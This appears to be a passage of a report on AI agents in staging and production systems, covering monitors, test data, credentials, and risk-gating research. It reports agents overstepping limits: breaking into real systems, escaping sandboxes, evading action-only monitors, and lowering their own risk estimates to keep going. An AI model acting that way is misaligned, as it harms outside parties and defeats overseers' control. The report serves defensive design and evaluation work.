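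### What a reviewer loses without the reasoning

The research model's case is the best argument for showing a monitor the agent's reasoning. The offline monitor flagged this incident, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. The monitor flagged none of the user's turns, commands or results. A break-in at a real company can produce the same commands and replies as a break-in at an invented one. In this incident, the model's own remark was the clearest sign that the company was real.

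*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading the chain of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, alongside other safety methods, while acknowledging that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Anthropic likewise regards auto mode and monitors that read reasoning as complementary. An agent may break a rule while hiding its intentions, or write down a harmful purpose while taking actions that look harmless.

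Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two imperfect measures that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. Monitoring only actions is not safe either. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, says that recent models told to leave a simulated sandbox evaded an action-only monitor more often than earlier ones.

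A developer can use both kinds of reviewer and stop the agent when either objects. Judging by Anthropic's results, this would have caught all three incidents. The monitor without reasoning would have caught Mythos 5, and the one with reasoning would have caught the other two. Using both also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions, someone would have to deal with between 40 and 80 false alarms, depending on how often both flagged the same action.

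Reviewers from the same developer may also share a weakness. If Claude models tend to assume that a situation is simulated, Anthropic's offline monitor, itself a Claude model, may have had the same bias. A reviewer from another company might have been harder to convince, but Anthropic's assessment doesn't make this comparison.

For evaluations by outside partners, Anthropic now asks for a live monitor that watches the model's thinking, actions and network traffic, and that is told the scope of the exercise. A monitor with a list of permitted addresses doesn't have to decide whether a website is simulated, because connecting to any other address is a violation either way. But the list has to be correct. In the AISI runs where the prompt wrongly prohibited a network that the solution required, a monitor enforcing the same rule would have stopped agents for following the intended solution.

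## Real data and live credentials in test systems

A staging system can start out fully separate from production and, two years later, be connected to it in several places under the same name. Each step usually seems sensible. A programmer who can't reproduce a customer's bug with invented records copies the customer table. Someone testing refunds uses the live key for the payment service. A contractor's test account remains after the contractor leaves.

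Redgate, which sells database tools, says developers typically copy production databases to check that their changes will work. Live code can also depend on development databases. An anonymous response on database consultant Brent Ozar's blog describes development databases that used to be replicas, which are copies kept in sync with another database. To cope with possible overwrites, programmers sometimes released live code that queried both the development and the production database. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies protect production carefully but treat other environments as "temporary spaces with lower risk".

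Most figures on how often organisations use real data in test systems come from companies that sell products to address the problem. Perforce sells software that disguises personal data in test systems, and it paid for the survey of 280 managers and executives reported in *The 2025 State of Data Compliance and Security Report* (2025). Of those surveyed, 95% said their organisations used sensitive data in software testing at least sometimes, and 70% said often or very often. Nearly half said their organisations kept between three and ten copies of each production dataset outside production. The survey covered only organisations that handle sensitive consumer data, so these figures aren't estimates for companies in general.

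The survey's figures on breaches are less reliable. In 2025, 60% of respondents reported a breach or theft of sensitive data outside production. The next survey, of more than 500 leaders, put the figure at 34% (Perforce, 2026). The 2025 question covered breaches at any time in the past, so the figure should not fall if the same companies answer the same question again. A different sample or different wording therefore probably explains much of the drop. The 2026 survey also found that 99% of organisations had rules requiring them to disguise data, and 84% allowed exceptions.

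### The breach Microsoft disclosed in January 2024

On 19 January 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that attackers had been reading some of its employees' email. It identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. They had got in through a test account in late November, and Microsoft detected them on 12 January.

Microsoft (2024) gave more detail on 25 January about how the attackers got in. The account belonged to an old non-production tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users. The account had no multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The attackers guessed its password by trying a few common ones, slowly enough to avoid notice.

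From there they found and took over an old test application with "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment". They used its privileges to authorise applications of their own, which could open corporate mailboxes. Microsoft says they accessed a very small percentage of its email accounts, but these included the accounts of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff.

The word "test" correctly described what the account and the application were for, and was misleading only about what someone could reach through them. We don't know whether the word also led Microsoft's staff to neglect them. Microsoft calls both "legacy", and companies neglect old systems whatever they are called. Microsoft doesn't explain why a test application had such broad access.

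Multifactor authentication would probably have blocked this way in. Removing the application's privileges would have protected the mailboxes however the attackers got in, and also from an employee or AI agent who came across the application by accident. Microsoft says its current policies would require multifactor authentication if a team set up the same tenant today. The company also promised to apply its current standards to older systems like this one, even where this disrupted work. It advises other organisations to review the privileges of every account and application, especially those that nobody recognises or uses.

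In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the attackers had reached its source code. By March, Microsoft (2024) had found that they were using information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained passwords or keys that customers had shared with Microsoft. A list of everything the test application could open would have included the mailboxes but not the other systems that the emails helped the attackers reach.

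### What the rules allow

Security standards generally require organisations to keep test and production environments apart. Most also discourage real data in testing, but few prohibit it outright.

The payment card industry has some of the most specific rules. Companies that handle card payments must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Requirement 6.5.3 of version 4.0.1 requires them to separate pre-production environments from production and enforce the separation with access controls. Assessors check the network and access settings as well as the written policy, so calling a server "staging" does not meet the requirement.

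Requirement 6.5.5 begins, "Live PANs are not used in pre-production environments". A PAN, or primary account number, is the long number on a payment card. The exception allows live PANs in a test environment that is inside the cardholder data environment, the protected systems that handle card data, and meets all the standard's applicable requirements. Old numbers may still work, because an expired card's replacement often has the same number with a new expiry date, so the company has to confirm that nobody can pay with them.

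Under Requirement 6.5.6, the company must remove test data and test accounts before a system moves from staging to production, because attackers could otherwise use them to get in.

ISO/IEC 27001:2022, an international standard for managing information security, covers the subject much more briefly. AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.8.31* quotes control 8.31: "Development, testing and production environments shall be separated and secured." Control 8.33 requires organisations to select, protect and manage test information appropriately. It doesn't ban real data or set out an exception. AuditFront recommends using production data only as a documented exception, with formal authorisation, restricted access, logging and secure deletion afterwards. This is advice on meeting the control, and a certified company may have chosen looser rules.

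NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards used by US federal agencies. Control SA-3(2) requires organisations to "approve, document, and control the use of live data in preproduction environments" and to protect those environments "at the same impact or classification level as any live data" in them. NIST suggests using dummy data to reduce the risk. A similar Australian government rule, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *ISM-1420*, bars production data from a test environment unless the organisation secures that environment to the same level as production.

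The European Union is stricter with banks and other financial firms, which may store only "anonymised, pseudonymised, or randomised production data" outside production. They may make an exception "for specific testing occasions, for limited periods of time", if the relevant department approves and they report it to the staff who manage technology risk. Even the basic rule allows data that can be traced to real people, because anyone with the additional information linking pseudonymised records to names can re-identify them. The separation between environments must cover accounts, data and connections, which comes closer to defining reach than anything in the other standards.

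Data protection authorities focus on the people whose data is used in tests. *Sheet n°11* (2020), from France's authority, CNIL, advises that "'Real' production data should not be used during the development and testing phase", because the company did not collect it for testing. Spain's authority, AEPD, advises avoiding personal data in tests "where possible". Its *Personal Data Breaches* allows such data where strictly necessary, if the organisation documents why its use is necessary and proportionate and protects it according to the risk. It also quotes guidance for EU institutions that allows especially sensitive data, such as health records, in tests only with each person's explicit consent.

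AEPD adds that the risk may be higher in a test environment than in production, because more outside contractors may have access, the data may sit with a different cloud provider, and the code is less reliable. If so, the label "test" is a reason to take more care.

Nearly all these rules permit real data under some conditions, so an organisation can follow them and still have real customer data in staging. Under the exception for financial firms, the same server may hold real records one week and none the next.

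### Masking, synthetic data and smaller copies

Masking replaces identifying details in a copy of real data with invented ones of the same form, such as a plausible name or a valid-looking phone number. It has to be consistent, because if the masking software replaces one email address with different ones in the booking and payment tables, any test that matches the tables by address will fail.

Removing names doesn't make people anonymous. Suppose a masked copy still shows the postal district, year of birth and sex of 40,000 customers. With 200 districts and 60 birth years, there are 24,000 possible combinations. If the customers were spread evenly across them, about 19% would have a combination that no other customer shared. With full dates of birth, the figure would be more than 99%. Anyone with another list that contains names and the same details, such as a leaked marketing database,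 could then identify many of the customers. Free-text fields can identify people without any matching, as in a note that reads "call Mrs Okafor's daughter".

Obscuring more details protects people better but makes the data less useful. For example, a programmer testing a pensioners' discount needs realistic ages. In Perforce's 2025 survey, 54% of respondents said degraded data quality was one reason they didn't protect all their sensitive data, and 61% cited slower innovation. Perforce has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a product to people with those concerns.

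Synthetic data consists of invented records. Records that a person or a simple program makes up from scratch expose nobody, but they contain only the oddities their author thought of. Real tables contain others, such as couples who share an email address and bookings made in the hour when the clocks went back. A program that learns from real records may reproduce more of these oddities, but it may also reproduce an unusual customer's record almost exactly. Redgate's *2025 State of the Database Landscape* (2025), another vendor's survey, found that 16% of organisations used purely synthetic data and 38% used masked production data. When a real record causes a fault, teams can improve their synthetic data by adding an invented record with the same peculiarity.

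A team can also copy only part of the production database. This exposes fewer people, though a leak is just as bad for each of them. The sample may also omit records the tests need. If one record in 5,000 triggers a fault, a random sample of 2,000 records will include none of those records about two times in three.

### Limiting what the test system can reach

Disguising the data does not limit what someone can do with stored credentials such as the PocketOS token. A narrow credential gives access to fewer systems and allows fewer operations on them. PCI DSS gives the example of a developer who has administrator rights in development and uses a separate account with ordinary rights for production.

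Expiry dates disable credentials that people forget, such as those left by a departed contractor, but the credentials still work until that date. Expiry can also fail unnoticed when a nightly job needs constant access, because someone will write a script to renew the credential automatically, and the script may keep running after the access is no longer needed.

A network rule that blocks outgoing connections to unapproved destinations is a useful second barrier. If staging can't connect to the production database, an agent there can't empty it directly, even with a valid password. But most test systems need some connections, for example to download software, and an approved service can provide a way out. OpenAI's agents began their route to Hugging Face at an internal package server. Some payment services also use the same address for test and live payments and distinguish them only by the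 key, so a rule based on addresses can't separate the two.

Audits find problems that these measures miss. Under the EU's rules, financial firms must check firewall rules and access rights at least every six months for systems that support critical functions. A bad connection that appears at a random time between such audits will last three months on average before the next one, which is a long time for an agent that runs hundreds of commands a day. PCI DSS also requires a company to confirm that its safeguards are in place after every significant change. A small program could run some checks far more often. For example, it could try to connect from staging to production every night and alert someone if it succeeds.

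### Names and addresses reserved for examples

Test data often includes web and email addresses. An invented address may already belong to someone, as in Irregular's exercise, or someone may register it later. For instance, many programmers gave their own machines names ending in `.dev` before Google acquired that ending and opened it to public registration in 2019.

In 1999 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, reserved several names to prevent this. Nobody can register a name ending in `.test`, `.example` or `.invalid`. The public directory that turns names into network addresses has no entries for them, so an agent that looks up `shop.test` on the open internet gets an error. A team can still make the name work inside its own network by running a private directory that points it to a test machine.

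The names `example.com`, `example.net` and `example.org` are also reserved, but they have entries in the public directory. A request to `example.com` reaches a real, harmless web page, so an agent that gets an answer from it has a working internet connection.

Some network addresses are also reserved. Three blocks of 256 addresses, beginning `192.0.2`, `198.51.100` and `203.0.113`, are set aside for documentation, and no public website should have one. They suit manuals and sample records, but machines in a working test network normally use private addresses, such as those beginning with `10`, which routers on the public internet don't forward. A private address can still lead to a production machine inside a company's own network, so using one protects only outsiders.

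Reserved domain names prevent a fictional web address from matching a real one, but they don't cover company or software package names. An agent that searches for a company by name can still find a real business. Irregular reports that one model went to a different site with a somewhat similar name and found publicly posted credentials. A `.test` address also makes it obvious that the task is an exercise, which is a problem for evaluators who want a model to believe its environment is real.

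In ordinary staging systems, it helps if masked data is obviously fake. Good masking makes invented customers look real, so an agent can't tell from a table whether its records describe real people. If every masked customer has an `example.com` address, the agent has a strong hint that the data is masked, and an email sent by mistake won't reach a stranger.

### An audit of one staging system

Suppose a company runs lending software for 60 public libraries. Its staging system, `loans-staging`, has a note on the login page that reads "Safe to test: no real borrowers, no effects outside this machine". The company wants to let an AI agent work there and asks an auditor whether the note is true.

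Tenable's *Separate Test Environments* reproduces an older NIST explanation, under which a test environment is separate if nothing done there affects the live system and no live information passes into the test environment by accident. The auditor uses this standard and adds a third condition, that nothing done in the test environment affects outsiders.

To check the data, the auditor uses a program that compares each column with production and reports only how many values match, so nobody has to read real borrowers' records. For each saved credential, the auditor queries the service for the credential's permissions instead of attempting a deletion.

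| What the auditor checks | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers' records | Invented names and email addresses, but real dates of birth, postcodes and librarians' notes | Fail |
| 14 saved credentials | 12 work only in staging, one can read the public book catalogue, and one can send email from the live account | Fail |
| Outgoing connections | The production database is blocked, but the email service is open | Fail |
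| 31 user accounts | Four belong to former staff, and an old load-testing account can administer the whole company's login system | Fail |
| Web addresses in the test data | A charity has registered the address of an invented library | Fail |
| Recovery | Last night's backup restores in 40 minutes | Pass |

The load-testing account is the most urgent problem because whoever controls it could give themselves access to everything the company runs. As in the Microsoft breach, an old test account can be used to reach systems outside the test environment. The auditor has the account disabled the same day.

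The email problem is easier to miss because it comes from two faults, each of which would be fairly harmless alone. The masking software had invented plausible addresses at well-known email providers, and some of them belong to strangers. The test system also sends email through a live account, so if the agent tested the overdue reminders, these people would receive messages about books they had never borrowed.

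The system may keep the name `loans-staging`, which correctly describes its purpose. The company has to remove the note until it has made repairs. Over the next week, its programmers replace the librarians' notes with invented ones, shorten the postcodes and change each date of birth to another in the same year. They change the borrowers' email addresses to ones at `example.com` and give the invented library's website a name ending in `.example`. They also delete the former employees' accounts and replace the live email credential with one for a program that stores messages without sending them. The network now blocks connections to the real email service.

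The auditor repeats the checks and allows one exception. Staging may keep its access to the book catalogue because the access is read-only, the catalogue is public, and the credential expires after 90 days. The new note reads "Checked 3 March: masked borrowers, no outgoing email, read-only access to the public catalogue. Valid until 1 June or until the data, credentials or connections change."

In April a programmer needs real loan records to reproduce a fault. The company approves a copy for three days, following a procedure like the University of Twente's, which starts with a test plan and an entry in the register of data processing. Before copying the records, a script removes the note from the login page and suspends the agent's access. The company restores both only after someone has deleted the copy and run the data check again.

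## Estimating stakes from permissions, data and connections

An audit like the one at the library company takes days, and its results can be out of date by the time an agent next logs in. But the agent, or the platform that runs its commands, can look up many of the same facts in the seconds before an action. Those facts give a much better estimate of the stakes than the word "staging" does.

### Reading the signals safely

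A careless check can do damage too. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) includes instructions for agents to run risky checks on a copy and to confirm afterwards that the check changed nothing. An agent can get most of the facts it needs here just by reading.

A credential's permissions set an upper limit on what the agent can do with it. The agent can check them safely by querying the service that issued the credential, rather than by attempting a deletion. For example, PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, has a function that reports whether a login may delete from a table, and it doesn't touch the table. If a service offers no such query, it is safest to assume that the credential can do everything the service allows. This assumption would have been nearly correct for the token at PocketOS.

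Permissions don't show which system a command will reach. To find out, the platform can compare the connection's address with a list of production addresses kept outside the staging machine. It should use the address of the connection it has opened rather than a hostname, because a hostname can point to a different machine after a release. The firewall's rules show where else the machine may connect. The operating system can also list currently open connections, though this misses those made by a job that runs only at night.

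Live traffic is a strong sign of real use. Databases and web servers count the requests they receive, and an agent can read these counts without disrupting anyone. Steady changes from hundreds of users probably mean production, although some teams replay recorded traffic on staging. A lack of traffic is much weaker evidence that a system is not in real use, because a payroll database may sit idle for four weeks and then be used to pay everyone on the 28th.

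An agent can judge the data by its column names, row count and the age of its newest record, without reading anyone's personal details. If the newest record was created two minutes ago, that suggests a live system, while one from last night suggests a copy, which may still describe real people. Old data can be as sensitive as new data, so age is better evidence of whether a system is live than of how much harm a leak would do.

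Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?* that a database command beginning with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading data, isn't always harmless, because it can call functions that change things. In PostgreSQL, one such function disconnects other users. A read-only login is a better safeguard than checking the command's wording.

An action can also harm systems that depend on its target. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this harm for repairs to online services made up of many small programs. Its tool, GuardedAct, rehearses each repair in a simplified replica. For every service within three steps of the target, it multiplies a weight for the service's traffic by the fraction of the rehearsal during which the service ran badly. The sum of these products is the repair's "blast radius".

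This method needs a complete map of which services depend on which, but real maps have gaps. For instance, live code sometimes reads from a development database, and the map may not include that dependency. A database's list of connections can reveal programs missing from the map.

A domain registration record or an account number may show that a system belongs to someone other than the organisation that set the task. The agent should then stop unless it has the owner's permission, however useful finishing the task would be, because the organisation has no right to accept possible harm on the owner's behalf. Opus 4.7 carried on in most replays despite seeing such a record, so a platform shouldn't leave this decision to the agent.

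### Backups and other ways to undo an action

A backup lowers the stakes only if the team can restore it in time. The platform can look up when the backup was made, where it is stored and when someone last restored one successfully. A backup that is lost along with the original, as at PocketOS, should not lower the estimate.

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have permission to restore it, and no one outside can have seen the change or acted on it. They sort actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further step reaches an acceptable result at a known cost), hard to recover and irreversible. Their program treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

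Their experiments show how undoing an agent's action can cause a loss. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes kept that work, but left the file for a person to sort out when both edits had touched the same line. In another experiment, an agent created a database table and a colleague added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. These tests were small and artificial, but the same kind of loss could easily happen on a busy production system, where people keep working after the agent's mistake.

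Designers disagree about how much a backup should lower the estimated stakes of an action. Waghmare and Sufi let a platform put an action in a safer class if the platform first confirms that it has saved the earlier state. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) has a stricter rule that still counts a deletion as permanent even if a backup exists. The strict rule will interrupt more harmless work, but an agent can't get around it by claiming to have a backup. A platform that uses the lenient rule should make the backup itself.

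### Dry runs and previews

Many tools offer a dry run, which lists what a command would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. Terraform, a program for managing cloud systems, can list everything a proposed change would create, alter or destroy.

A preview is most useful if the agent first writes down what it expects to see. If the task is to remove one disposable table and the preview lists 22, something is wrong, regardless of the machine's name.

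Some commands that look like previews make real changes. In PostgreSQL, `EXPLAIN` shows how the database would carry out a deletion, but `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` performs the deletion too. The system can also change between the preview and the command. Terraform reduces this danger by letting users save a plan and apply exactly that plan. No preview shows effects outside the tool, such as an automatic email to every customer whose booking is deleted.

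An agent can also try a change inside a transaction, a group of database changes that the user can cancel before making them final. The agent can count the affected rows and then cancel. But one database tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested made each change final before reporting back, when it was too late to cancel. On a live database, an unfinished transaction can also block customers who need the same rows.

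Some actions cannot be tested safely in advance. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses how closely to examine each action. It uses a sandbox only for changes that are reversible or offer a dry run, and it can send serious irreversible changes to a person.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an agent is about to act on a system labelled "staging". Let p be the chance that the target is real, L the loss if it is, s the chance that a check would catch the error, and C the cost of the check. Going ahead without checking has an expected loss of p × L. Checking costs C and leaves an expected loss of (1 − s) × p × L. The agent should therefore check first if

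s × p × L > C

Suppose a company that plans school bus routes finds that 2% of its "staging" credentials reach production. An agent is about to delete an old table of routes, and if the table is actually the live one, the company will lose $500,000. A check costs $20 of an engineer's time and always catches the error, so s = 1. Without the check, the expected loss is 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000, or 500 times the cost of checking. The check would break even at p = $20 ÷ $500,000, or 1 in 25,000.

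The company therefore doesn't need an accurate value of p, because the check would be worthwhile even if p were 0.02% instead of 2%. Good estimates are scarce. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a similar product of probability, severity and blast radius, and warns that harmful actions are too rare to give reliable rates. Even a company that audited 150 staging credentials and found none that reached production couldn't rule out a rate of about 2%.

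The same work points out that risk accumulates over a long task. If each step has a chance h of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful step in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 1 in 1,000, an agent that takes 300 steps has about a 26% chance of causing harm at least once.

The rule compares checking with going ahead, but an agent can also decline to act. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that rely on stored information, includes this option. It uses the example of a delivery address saved 60 days ago. An agent can reasonably send a packet of printed documents there without checking the address, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does.

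Declining becomes important when checks can be wrong. Suppose the bus company's check is right 95% of the time, whether or not the target is real, and leaving the table alone for now costs $200. The table below gives the expected cost of each choice, with p still at 2%. After a check, the agent takes whichever option then has the lower expected cost.

| Loss if the target is real | Go ahead | Check first | Decline |
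|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $20 | $35 | $200 |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $84 | $200 |
| $500,000 | $10,000 | $220 | $200 |

Even after a reassuring result, there is about a 1 in 930 chance that the table is live, so with $500,000 at stake the expected loss is more than $500. The agent would decline whatever this check found, so running it wastes $20. The agent needs a better check, or a second one that fails for different reasons.

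Wang and colleagues tested a program based on this reasoning in a simulated set of everyday tools. It did 33.9% less checking than a fixed policy with the same information, and let the agent go ahead in 44% of cases instead of 39%. Neither policy approved a harmful action at the gate. On a broader measure, harm was still 7%, compared with 69% when the agent always went ahead. In a second environment, the reduction in checking was smaller, at 21.3%, and task results were slightly worse.

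### Updating the estimate

The agent should update p as evidence arrives. Suppose the agent at the bus company sees that hundreds of users have changed records in the past minute. If half of production databases show such traffic at any time but only 1% of staging databases do, the likelihood ratio is 50, meaning the traffic is 50 times as likely on production as on staging.

The agent applies it by converting 2% into odds of 2 to 98 and multiplying the first number by 50. The new odds are 100 to 98, so p is now about 50% and the expected loss about $250,000. Independent evidence with the same ratio, such as a match on the list of production addresses, would raise p to about 98%. A dashboard that graphs the same traffic counter would add no new evidence.

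The ratio depends on how common convincing imitations are. In a hacking exercise, where evaluators often build systems that look busy, the same traffic might be only twice as likely on a real system as on an imitation.

Counting copies of a label as separate evidence can make the agent's estimate too low. Suppose that, after seeing the traffic, the agent reads "staging" in the hostname, a folder and a variable, and counts each as making staging ten times as likely. Its estimate falls from 50% to about 0.1%, although the copies add no new information, because the company measured its starting figure of 2% among credentials already labelled "staging". If the possible loss were $10,000, this mistake would reduce the agent's estimate of the expected loss from about $5,000 to $10, and the agent would skip a $20 check that it should have made.

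### How well scoring systems work

Agents don't reliably adjust to the stakes on their own. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 kinds of routine operations work, each worded in 32 ways. Half the wordings placed the operation on a contained system and half on a shared or production one, while the test environment stayed the same. The agents acted in 65.5% of the contained cases and 64.0% of the shared or production cases.

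This comes closer to testing the labels "staging" and "production" than the experiments compared earlier. The high-impact wording could also describe wider effects, so it doesn't test the labels alone. But if a reassuring label made these agents much less careful, an alarming one should have made them noticeably more careful, and it hardly did. The agents ran without asking for approval and included several small models, so other agents may respond more.

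The agents were much more sensitive to whether the instruction named its target. When it did, 68% of the runs in which they acted were correct and within bounds. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", this fell to 9%. Naming the exact database may therefore prevent more accidents than warning an agent that production is important. Agents also exceeded their authority most often on shared systems, in 77% of runs involving infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with 16% of those involving software releases.

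An earlier study, *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that agents often took actions they could recognise as risky. Nine models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when the actions were described to them, but acted safely in at most 26% of cases when put in the same situations as agents. The researchers had chosen situations where agents had already gone wrong, which lowers the second figure, and the models are now old. Agents acted safely much more often when a separate call to the same model was asked only to criticise the proposed action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe behaviour rose from 18% to 80%.

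Multiplying an action's chance of failure by the severity of the consequences is hard to improve on. Zhang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which actions to check, in a simulation where each run had 20 actions. When they checked the actions most likely to fail, 14.75% of runs caused serious harm. Their own system, which also considered consequences and reversibility, reduced this to 7.02%. Ranking actions by probability times severity reduced it further, to 5.82%, but sent 45% more actions to people for approval. The researchers assumed how well each type of check would work, so these figures are useful for comparing the rules but not for predicting their performance in real use.

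GuardedAct reduced damage in a more concrete test, in which Cai and colleagues caused 500 faults in a small test copy of a social network. When a language model made repairs without review, it harmed 25.6% of the services that had been healthy. GuardedAct, which rehearses repairs before approving them, lowered this to 5.2%. The rehearsals took about eight seconds per action. GuardedAct also sent 35% of actions to people, so human review may explain part of the reduction. Stricter settings reduced harm further, but the strictest required people to review 80% of actions. The system can also approve a repair that looks safe but is applied to the wrong service.

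A gate that always refuses actions that can't be undone is too strict for customer service, because customers often want things that nobody can reverse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that searches a handwritten map for steps that would reverse an action and refuses the action if the result scores too low. It was tested with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, but one model's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure success at the task, not prevented harm.

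Tools often come with labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their own draft ratings for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. For 20 tools, the draft ratings required approval but the labels would have let an agent proceed without it. The draft ratings are not a reliable standard either. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system, he agreed with only 75 and thought most of the others were too lenient. Anyone who writes such ratings should record how an action would be undone, so that others can test it.

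### The cost of constant checks

If an agent makes 500 changes a day, a $20 check on each would cost $10,000 a day. Most of these checks would be redundant, because once the bus company has confirmed which system a credential connects to and what it permits, the result holds until the connection or the permissions change. One $20 check that covers 200 actions costs ten cents per action.

False alarms add to the cost of checking. Suppose a check stops 10% of harmless actions and each delay costs $200. With p at 2%, this adds about $20 to the $20 price of the check. Checking an action that could lose $1,500 would then cost about $40 and save $30 on average.

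A platform can also check only the actions that could affect something outside the agent's sandbox. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox and needs approval for anything beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews these requests. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer denied seven, and Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those. A user approving actions by hand would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three.

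Asking users too many questions can also make a system less safe. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its employees had told Codex to run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox, and such a command can do almost anything.

By OpenAI's own figures, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved and blocked 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. The reviewer can't detect harm done inside the sandbox, so the sandbox's boundary has to be in the right place.

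### Anthropic's practices for evaluators

After the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it says it also follows. The practices don't apply to ordinary customers, whose models don't have reduced safeguards.

The test environment should have no internet access by default. Its only outside connection should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the environment. Evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. When they test whether the model can break out, they should first let it look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, and tell it to stop and report if it escapes. Anthropic recommends running this test without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape does no harm.

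Evaluators should then confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent whose target is offline will often look for another way to finish. The prompt should list the permitted targets, actions and networks. It should state each limit as an instruction, because a misconfiguration could make a claim about the environment false. Evaluators should give the live monitor the same limits, and it should alert a person and end the run if the agent crosses them.

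Verifying the environment costs little compared with the harm it can prevent, because one check covers many runs. Suppose a check costs $2,000 and is done once before a series of 5,000 runs. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, about one break-in per 23,500 runs, the series would produce about 0.2 break-ins. A check that prevented them all would pay for itself if a break-in cost more than about $9,400.

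The US government has since published similar advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA. Its ten voluntary practices include verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work after an incident.

### Sealed tests and realistic ones

Irregular argues that some tests are unrealistic without controlled internet access. A model that can't look things up or download tools the way real attackers can may seem less dangerous than it is, so its developer may release it with too little protection. AISI had given its agents internet access for a similar reason.

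Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that several security experts thought the most capable models may need environments with no outside connection at all. OpenAI's agents had got past ordinary network restrictions, so a rule that blocks the internet may not be enough.

Irregular wants internet access only for some tests and Anthropic allows exceptions, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. For those tests, Anthropic works with the evaluator to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope. It is harder to say how realistic a sealed environment can be. Evaluators can copy in manuals, software packages and old websites, which would cover much of what an attacker reads, but they can't easily copy everything else. The research model noticed that a file store was missing and that replies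 came too fast.

How much these flaws matter depends on the purpose of the test. A model that suspects a simulation can still show whether it is able to break into a server, but the test becomes much less useful for learning whether the model would attack a stranger, since it may think no stranger is involved. However, giving a model the means to attack real strangers puts people at risk without their consent, and Irregular's need for realism doesn't justify that. A sensible default is to seal tests of ability, and to open a connection only when the evaluator can say what the test would miss without it and can stop a run immediately. Irregular's usual turnaround of 48 to 72 hours leaves little time for this preparation, so developers may have to accept slower results.

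### Keeping the decision outside the agent

An agent that estimates the stakes of its own actions may settle on whatever number lets it continue. When researchers asked Mythos 5 why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate of the chance that a target was real from 5% to 1% or 2%. With $500,000 at stake, even a 1% chance would have justified checking first. But an agent can also skip the check by deciding that the loss would be small or that checking would prove nothing.

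Anthropic found that when Mythos 5 saw evidence that it was online, it sometimes wrote that its plan would work on both live and simulated systems. The agent should instead have asked whether the step would be acceptable if the environment were real.

The parts of the decision that don't require the agent's judgement should therefore be handled outside the agent. The platform can look up permissions, compare addresses, make the backup and block the command. The people responsible for a system should use audits to set the loss figures and the starting value of p before any task begins. A separate reviewer should assess any action that still needs judgement. Trębacz and colleagues explain that an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle. Ji and colleagues suggest that the operating system should intercept the most destructive commands, so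 that protection remains even if both the model and the software around it fail.

The agent may still notice things that no fixed rule covers, such as a customer's name or a strange error. A platform can use such observations safely if they can only raise the estimated risk. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, works in roughly this way. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that the agent and a set of fixed rules rate the risk of each action separately, and the system uses the higher rating. If one of the checkers breaks, the system counts its rating as high risk.

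Outside checks can fail too. Someone has to keep the list of production addresses up to date, because a database missing from it will look safe to every agent. Much then depends on how the platform handles unfamiliar cases. *AgentTrust* (2026), a program that compares actions with known dangerous patterns, normally allows any action that matches none of them. For deletions, the bus company should instead treat an unlisted database as production until someone has checked it.
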